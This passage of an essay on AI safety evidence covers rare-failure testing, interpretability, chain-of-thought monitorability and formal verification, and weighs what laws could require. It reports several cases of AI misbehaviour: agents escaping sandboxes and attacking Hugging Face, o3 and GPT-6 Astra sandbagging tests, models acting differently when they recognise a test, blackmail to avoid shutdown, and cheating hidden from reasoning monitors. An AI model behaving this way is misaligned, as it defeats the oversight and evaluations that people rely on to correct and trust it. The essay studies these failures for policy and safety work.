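If the tests leave out a small share s of real uses, the model might fail every time in those cases, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 3/n to roughly 3/n + s. Running more of the same tests lowers 3/n but not s. If one use in 10,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, a service with a billion uses a day could still have 100,000 failures a day, however many of those tests the model had passed.

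Developers can narrow the gap by testing models on conversations like those their users have. OpenAI has a method for this called deployment simulation. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), the method loses precision once the behaviour is rare enough. Past conversations are also an imperfect guide to future ones, because people give a more capable model new kinds of work and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

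Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong at each step, it will do so in about 1% of 1,000-step tasks. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but an agent's later steps depend on what it found and did earlier. A thousand tests of 50 steps each are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave at step 900.

Independent trials are hard to count when agents can communicate. Most of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been sharing a message board, so their decisions were not independent, and under the rule of three the attack should be counted as closer to one failure than to 700.

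The same reasoning applies to clean results. If a developer runs 30,000 agents in 30 separate groups, each with its own shared network, and nothing goes wrong, the bound for anything an agent does alone is 1 in 10,000 per agent. But the developer has run only 30 trials of anything agents do only after they have found one another, so the bound for that behavior is one group in ten.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

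A model's answers are partly random, so a test that records one answer to each question can easily miss a harmful answer that the model gives occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in five small open models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get round its safeguards, and had another model judge the replies. For each request, they first collected the single reply made up of the model's most likely word at every step, then 10,000 random replies.

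| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies the researchers sampled per request affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few replies, but less safe when they sampled more than about 1,000.

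The judge may have wrongly flagged some replies as harmful. If it checked 10,000 replies to each request and wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of harmless requests. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it found a harmful reply to only 17.9% of the requests it checked for Olmo-3-7B. Its errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Still, testing for very rare failures requires a judge that makes mistakes less often than those failures occur.

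Generating 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also tested a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model to make harmful replies more likely, collect replies from this unsafe copy, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, although 500 samples from the original would usually contain no harmful reply. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and to the exact probability of each reply, which outside testers often lack. It can also miss a harm that the original model produces but the unsafe copy does not.

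Angell and colleagues also found that an innocuous rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often harmful replies will occur when millions of people phrase the request in their own way.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by varying the prompts and breaking the event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long reply. The researchers try variations on those prompts and find that one in ten produces a much longer reply. After four such rounds, they have reached an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, though in each round they only had to find something that happens one time in ten. They used this method to estimate the chance of extremely long replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,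 in some cases with as few as 200 prompts.

Their prompts are strings of word fragments picked at random using a second model's vocabulary. When they changed the second model, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. They say their figures allow fair comparisons between models but do not estimate how often something will happen in real use. Any failure rate depends on the collection of prompts used to measure it, so a developer who reports the rate without describing the collection gives very little information.

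### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Hydrologists estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years from perhaps a century of records. They can do this because the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few mathematical patterns. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied the same theory to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

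The researchers start by measuring, for each of perhaps 1,000 test questions, the probability p that the model responds in some harmful way. These probabilities may all be tiny. They convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful response.

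Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a harmful reply (10^−8), and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance (10^−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and according to the method it will shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the worst of a million about 1 in 340, so a developer who had never seen a harmful reply would have good reason to expect some.

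Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000. But the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been enormous. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

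Their errors were smaller on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the model's standing instructions and forecast which instructions would lead it to pick the bad option. But they acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

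The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 questions to 90,000. A forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. That seems optimistic, because nobody has checked whether the line holds beyond three orders of magnitude, and in one of their experiments overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

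The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. It would fail if attackers learned from their failures, if users found a new purpose for the model, or if the dangerous behaviour had a sharp trigger. For example, a model that misbehaved only after it found a message board would produce no rising trend in tests without one. For misuse by people who ask many similar questions, this is probably the best forecasting method available, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it, but it would not have helped predict the Hugging Face attack.

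### Drawing out what a system can do

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, at least with the tools it was given, but a test that finds none may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to get the model to show its full ability. Researchers call this work elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, tools, extra training or more time to reason.

Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), compared improvements made after a model's initial training with training a bigger model. Most of the improvements raised performance on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. They usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Somebody who steals a model, or downloads one its developer has published,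 can therefore make it considerably more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that breaks into a certain system 5% of the time has a 99% chance of getting in at least once in 100 tries, if the tries are independent. A developer who reports the 5% makes the model sound like a fairly unreliable assistant, but the relevant figure for the system's owner is the 99%.

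METR's measurements show how much a test result can depend on the success rate that testers require. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In August 2025 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours for a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes for 80%. Both figures are correct, but the longer one is more relevant to the risk from a hacker who can try again, and the shorter one to a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised.

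A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on ordinary questions. This doesn't show that models would do so without being instructed.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a chemistry test given to OpenAI's o3. During the test, o3 came across a document saying that any model that scored too high would not be released. In its written reasoning, it decided to get some answers wrong on purpose. The researchers had set up the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often models do it elsewhere.

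Extra training is the best-studied remedy for underperformance on tests. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few examples of good work was often enough to recover it fully, and reinforcement learning often succeeded when they had no examples. This is encouraging, but they had created the underperformance artificially. A model that avoided good answers during reinforcement learning might be harder to correct, because the training can only strengthen what the model tries.

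### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars from 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised the official American emissions test, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls up during the test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed official tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher road emissions by driving some of the cars with measuring equipment on board.

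Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can come to behave in a similar way without anybody intending it, because it has read a great deal about AI testing and many tests look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on AUROC, a measure of how well it told the two apart, on which guessing scores 0.5. Human judges scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents' work than on ordinary conversations, so test awareness may be most common in tests of agents, which matter most for control.

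Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives the clearest evidence of this. To reduce "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake, the researchers trained o3 to recall and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested it in more than 180 situations unlike those in its training. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%.

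But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered this reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test awareness caused part of the improvement. A regulator who saw only the fall from 13% to 0.4% would not have known about this uncertainty.

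Counting how often a model says it might be in a test gives a rough minimum for how often it recognises one. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model said this in about 13% of the sessions run by an automated examiner. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers need evidence from its internal workings to find that out.

Telling a model less about the test may not help much, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

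Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only a tenth of the trials then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so a clean run of 300,000 prompts counts as only 30,000. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, or from 10,000 possible failures a day to 100,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean record of any length sets no bound. Even the 1 in 10,000 bound is probably too low, because the tests a model fails to recognise are likely to be those that offer little chance to do harm.

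Testers can replay real work with the dangerous parts simulated, which comes closest to testing the model in real use. They can also compare how a model behaves in tests it seems to recognise with how it behaves in tests it doesn't, and treat a large difference as a failure in its own right. But as models improve, they will get better at spotting simulations. A regulator should therefore treat good behaviour in a test as weak evidence if the model could tell it was being tested.

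### What a testing duty could specify

A law that only requires developers to "test for catastrophic risks" lets them decide nearly everything that determines the result. A law could instead require them to report the conditions of each test, the number of trials, how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and the uncertainty that remains.

The test conditions include the model's version, its tools and standing instructions, the length of the tasks, whether agents could communicate, and the source of the prompts. These matter because a model's harness and instructions can greatly change how often it misbehaves. The developer should also have to say which real uses the tests left out, and rerun the tests when the conditions change significantly.

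Regulators should set the minimum number of trials, based on the failure rate they are willing to accept. If a rule required only that testing find no failures, it would reward developers for testing less. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, but almost no chance of passing 100,000. A single failure should not always disqualify a model. With one failure in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for no failures. A developer that finds one failure in a million trials therefore has much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than one that finds none in 1,000.

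Developers should have to report every test run, including failed ones. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 trials without a failure. If the developer tests 20 slightly different versions with the same failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. For the same reason, a developer that repairs a failure should restart its count of failure-free trials from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it didn't.

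When developers test for dangerous abilities, the law could require them, at a minimum, to use the best available tools, attempt each task many times, and give a copy of the model extra training to bring out any hidden abilities. Testers could check their methods by hiding an ability in another copy and trying to recover it. The developer would report how many hours and how much computation it used, so that a regulator could compare this with the resources available to a determined attacker.

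Testers can check their graders in a similar way, by planting known failures among the results. A developer might report that it ran 60,000 coding tasks of up to 500 steps, drawn from the previous month's real use, and that its grader found no attempt to leave the sandbox. It might add that the grader caught 80% of the planted attempts, and that the model showed signs of recognising a test in 2% of the runs. Leaving the 2% aside, the bound is 3/(0.8 × 60,000), or about one attempt in 16,000 tasks. An inspector could check this by repeating the tests. The claim covers only coding tasks of that length, so a regulator should not apply it to the model in general.

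For moderate harms, the best way to get more trials is a limited release. Suppose a developer released a model to 1% of its users, who used it ten million times a day. After 30 days without a failure, it would have 300 million trials, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100 million and to expect at most ten failures a day after full release. This is only sensible where the developer would notice failures and the public could tolerate a few of them. A developer should not use a limited release to learn how often a model helps people make nerve agents, and for harms that severe, a clean test record should never be enough by itself to justify release.

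## Evidence from inside the model: explanation, readable reasoning and proof

If passing every test isn't enough to justify releasing a model that might do severe harm, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on having thought of the right test. That evidence could come from the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, or a mathematical proof about its behaviour. Lawmakers need to know how much each kind of evidence can establish and whether developers could supply it today.

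### How researchers find concepts and circuits

As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. Models seem to store each concept as a pattern across many numbers, which lets them represent far more concepts than the list has entries. Researchers call these patterns features.

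Researchers often find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation x from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where dᵢ is a pattern in the dictionary, fᵢ is how strongly it is present, and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns at once. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and guess what it stands for.

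Researchers have to test their guess about what a pattern represents by experiment, because the pattern could accompany a concept without affecting what the model does. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up far enough, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how to diagram a circuit, a chain of features leading from the prompt to the answer. The researchers replaced some components of an 18-layer model with more readable substitutes, trained to imitate the originals, and traced how the features in this replacement model affected one another. They then used the method on a much larger Claude model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Claude model activated features for Texas, which led it to answer Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California,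 it answered Sacramento. Swaps like this are essential for checking the diagram, because it describes the replacement model and the original might work differently.

The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that even a good diagram shows only some of the model's internal steps. The work is a scientific achievement, but most of the prompts were short and simple, whereas a regulator would want to know about an agent several hundred steps into a task.

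### The search for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested in 2025 whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to believe that the programs scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to exploit those biases without admitting it. Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

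No other published experiment comes as close to a real inspection. But the teams' success was not due to interpretability alone, because the training data included documents describing the supposed biases, and searching the data helped them. An objective that arose by accident during reinforcement learning would leave no such documents. The teams also examined only one model, so the experiment could not measure how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

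### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces a tool that needs less compute. Let h be the activation at a middle layer and h_final the activation at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. The derivative ∂h_final/∂h measures how a small change in h affects h_final. The researchers average this derivative over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later words, to get one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into words in the usual way gives a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives.

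In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene et al., 2026), a set of invited responses, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe one of the experiments. While a model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish. The lens therefore shows concepts that the model uses to answer questions and reason, but misses much of its routine processing. According to Anthropic, a model that could not use these patterns still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning.

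Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to study test awareness. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it remarked that the situation was a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 such words, the remarks fell to 3% of runs and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. By the rule of three, seeing no attempts in the first 180 runs would have put the rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence, but without the test-related patterns it was 7%. Removing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, and in most runs it still declined on ethical grounds, but repeating the original test any number of times would not have revealed the higher rate.

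The researchers then tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25, even when the model's only task was to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a similar model without the planted objective. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an inspector who didn't would face 25 words for every layer and every position in the text, and even the researchers can't make sense of some lists. The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name, and well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns it reads. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

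### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Amodei made the best-known case for this research in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers currently discover a way around a model's safeguards only when someone stumbles on it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically, and they could also find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

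A related argument is that a deceptive system could produce whatever answers its examiners wanted, but that faking its internal reasoning would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument, but in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) he objects that interpretability does not meet the standard it sets for behavioural tests either. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. An investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

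One reader of the post replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Nanda thought the idea might help if it were feasible, but doubted that it was. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch problems that other methods miss.

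Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei wants a tool that detects most problems, whereas Nanda doubts that any single tool will be reliable enough to trust by itself with a superintelligent system, which for him means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In late 2025 his team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to methods it could test on practical tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for one thing.

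The Jacobian lens has not changed Nanda's view much. In his response to the paper, he reports reproducing the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public, and calls the work fantastic. But he expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and to be most useful for suggesting what to investigate next. I think he is right about the present tools, and the lens's inventors express similar reservations. A law should therefore not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

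A law could require developers to examine a frontier model's internals with the best available methods before release, and to report what they looked for as well as what they found. It could also guarantee inspectors the access that the losing team in the auditing game lacked. At least the companies that already have interpretability teams could meet both requirements without a scientific breakthrough.

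### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, and a second model can check it and flag problems. OpenAI learned from such reasoning that one of its agents had questioned whether copying a software package was allowed and then copied it anyway.

The reasoning a model writes while working is more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards. Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one.

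*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, gives two reasons for reading a model's chain of thought. A model can do only so much calculation before it produces the next word, so on a hard enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to think aloud when they don't need to. The first reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a habit that training could change, but it applies only to tasks that are hard for the model. The paper calls this kind of monitoring "fragile". Its authors included researchers at several leading AI companies and, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

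Training can destroy the evidence that a model's readable reasoning provides. Suppose a result that looks correct earns one point, and a monitor deducts a point whenever it finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. On a task that the model cannot do honestly, an honest failure and an openly planned cheat both score 0. A cheat that the model never mentions scores 1, so training strengthens it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025. A monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

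Developers can do similar damage without meaning to. If they reward final answers for looking good, the model may learn to make its reasoning look good too. They can also build models that do more of their thinking without words. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a "looped" design that passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

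### How OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, testers need cases where they already know the truth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three sorts of test. In the first, testers slip a hint into a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In the second, they set a problem with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they use a coding task where another program can establish whether the model cheated, and ask the monitor whether it did.

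The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

On these tests, Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods.

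OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested how well the models could control their reasoning or do without it.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about its wording or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The Institute's own version of that test | 48% | 93% |
| Maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning, by the time they take people | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
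| Deliberately wrong answers caught by a reader of the reasoning, when the model had instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

On one trivia question, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still gave the correct answer.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, but didn't tell it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed many attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught them all.

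The worst results concern sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on a test. Deliberate and accidental wrong answers look the same, so a monitor needs the model's reasoning to tell them apart. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate errors on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". That weakens the dangerous-capability tests the company relies on for its release decisions.

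These results have limits. In most of the tests, the researchers had told Astra to misbehave or hide. Astra also could not conceal long reasoning. When the researchers gave it hard maths problems to solve secretly during a programming job, a monitor with full access always detected it. The Institute had little time, did not test Astra as an agent, and warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

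OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra respects limits better than Sol and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The drop in flags is less reassuring because Astra is harder to monitor, so some of it may reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra became so much better at controlling its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the reasoning directly, and that the new architecture is not the cause. It says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it does not give the limit in the system card.

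### What a law could require about reasoning

Lawmakers could regulate monitorability now, because developers already know how to measure it. A law could require developers to publish results for every frontier model, including from tests in which the model tries to evade the monitor. It could also make them disclose any training that rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning and keep the full reasoning available to inspectors. In the Institute's tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

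A minimum score would be harder to set. OpenAI found that Astra made its cheating harder to detect on one of these tests when prompted to be less monitorable, so a model's score may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere. A developer might also raise the score by training its model to write more, without making the text any truer.

Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard. I think he is right, because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind rivals that don't. OpenAI has since proposed making monitorability the main condition for passing a first capability threshold. In the meantime, if monitorability falls sharply from one model to the next, a law could require stronger containment or other evidence, such as results from probes.

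### What a proof about a neural network states

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. For example, suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 1, computes a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and outputs a + b. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but checking two cases proves that the output never exceeds 1. If x is at least one half, b is zero and the output is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is less than one half, a is zero and the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

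Many larger networks also consist of units that output either zero or a simple sum. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of these cases. It expresses the network and the opposite of the claim as equations and inequalities, then looks for a solution, splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Any solution is a counterexample to the claim, and if none exists, the claim is true.

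Reluplex was tested on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and took five inputs, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of speeds, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex showed that some other claims were false, and it ran out of time on a few.

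The proof covers only the network's advice and assumes that the sensors are right, so it does not guarantee that two aircraft will never collide. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that they could fool image classifiers that a verification program had certified, because the proof did not account for this rounding.

Verification programs can now handle much larger networks, but mostly for claims such as "small changes to this picture don't change its label". Nobody can write "never helps anyone make a nerve agent" as an inequality about a model's inputs and outputs. That would remain true even if computers were fast enough to check a frontier model.

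### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would need a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

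Suppose an AI steers a warehouse robot. In the world model, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so at speed v it needs 0.1v + v²/4 metres to stop. Under the specification, the robot must never touch a person. If someone is standing one metre away, a speed of 1.8 metres per second is safe, because the robot stops in 0.99 metres. A small program can block any command to go faster, and engineers can prove properties of that program without understanding the AI. But if the floor is wet, or the person walks towards the robot, the robot may hit them even though the proof contains no mistake.

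Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs cannot cover the dangers people most want to prevent. He objects mainly to the world model. Proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful to people would require modeling the human body. A 2012 simulation of one of the simplest known bacteria took about ten hours to compute a single cell division. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect.

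Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Engineers can build it around the worst case within a range, and make the system shut down when its surroundings stop fitting the model. This works well for the robot, since assuming a wet floor only makes it slower. For the DNA machine, it means changing the specification. Engineers could prove that the machine refuses every sequence resembling a known pathogen. That would be useful, but it wouldn't prove the machine harmless, because a new pathogen might not resemble any known one.

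Dickson also doubts that a verifier could rely on the proof alone. A mathematician can check a theorem by reading its proof, but a proof about a machine is only as reliable as the description of the machine is accurate. Someone has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it in case anyone alters it. Supporters answer that seals and regular inspections can handle this, as they do in nuclear plants. I find that persuasive for one machine in a locked building, but much less so for software that runs on thousands of rented computers.

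The effort of writing proofs is becoming a weaker objection. Engineers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from thousands of specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Models have improved a good deal since. This progress helps with the verifier but doesn't supply a world model of human biology.

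Proof is therefore most promising where people designed the "world" themselves, as with computer systems. A regulator could already require proofs for a few small components on which everything else depends, such as the software that separates a sandbox from the internet. Such a proof could have ruled out the kind of route OpenAI's agents took out of their sandboxes, though it would not cover exposed passwords like those they used against Hugging Face.

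### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove that an AI is safe. They usually cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide which of all possible programs have that property.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send a launch command. Take any program P that never sends one, and write a new program that runs P and sends the command when P finishes. The new program sends the command only if P stops, so the checker could determine whether any such P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this for all programs.

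The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the two-case proof above and the proofs about seL4. A regulator also doesn't need a checker that always gives an answer. It can accept the programs whose developers supply a valid proof and refuse the rest, including some that are safe.

Gabriel Melo and colleagues make a similar point in a 2025 paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment problem*. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers could build systems from parts already proved to be aligned and require them to stop after a limited time. I doubt that anyone can yet prove that any useful part is aligned, but the obstacle is specifying what "aligned" means, not Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to existing models either. A frontier model does a fixed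 amount of arithmetic for each word on a computer with limited memory, so whether it is aligned is decidable in principle, though in practice there are far too many cases to check.

### Should release depend on a set level of understanding?

A law could forbid developers from releasing a frontier model until they understand it to a set degree. This is appealing because every other kind of evidence would mean more if someone could explain why the model behaves as it does. But it is hard to define a degree of understanding that an inspector could check.

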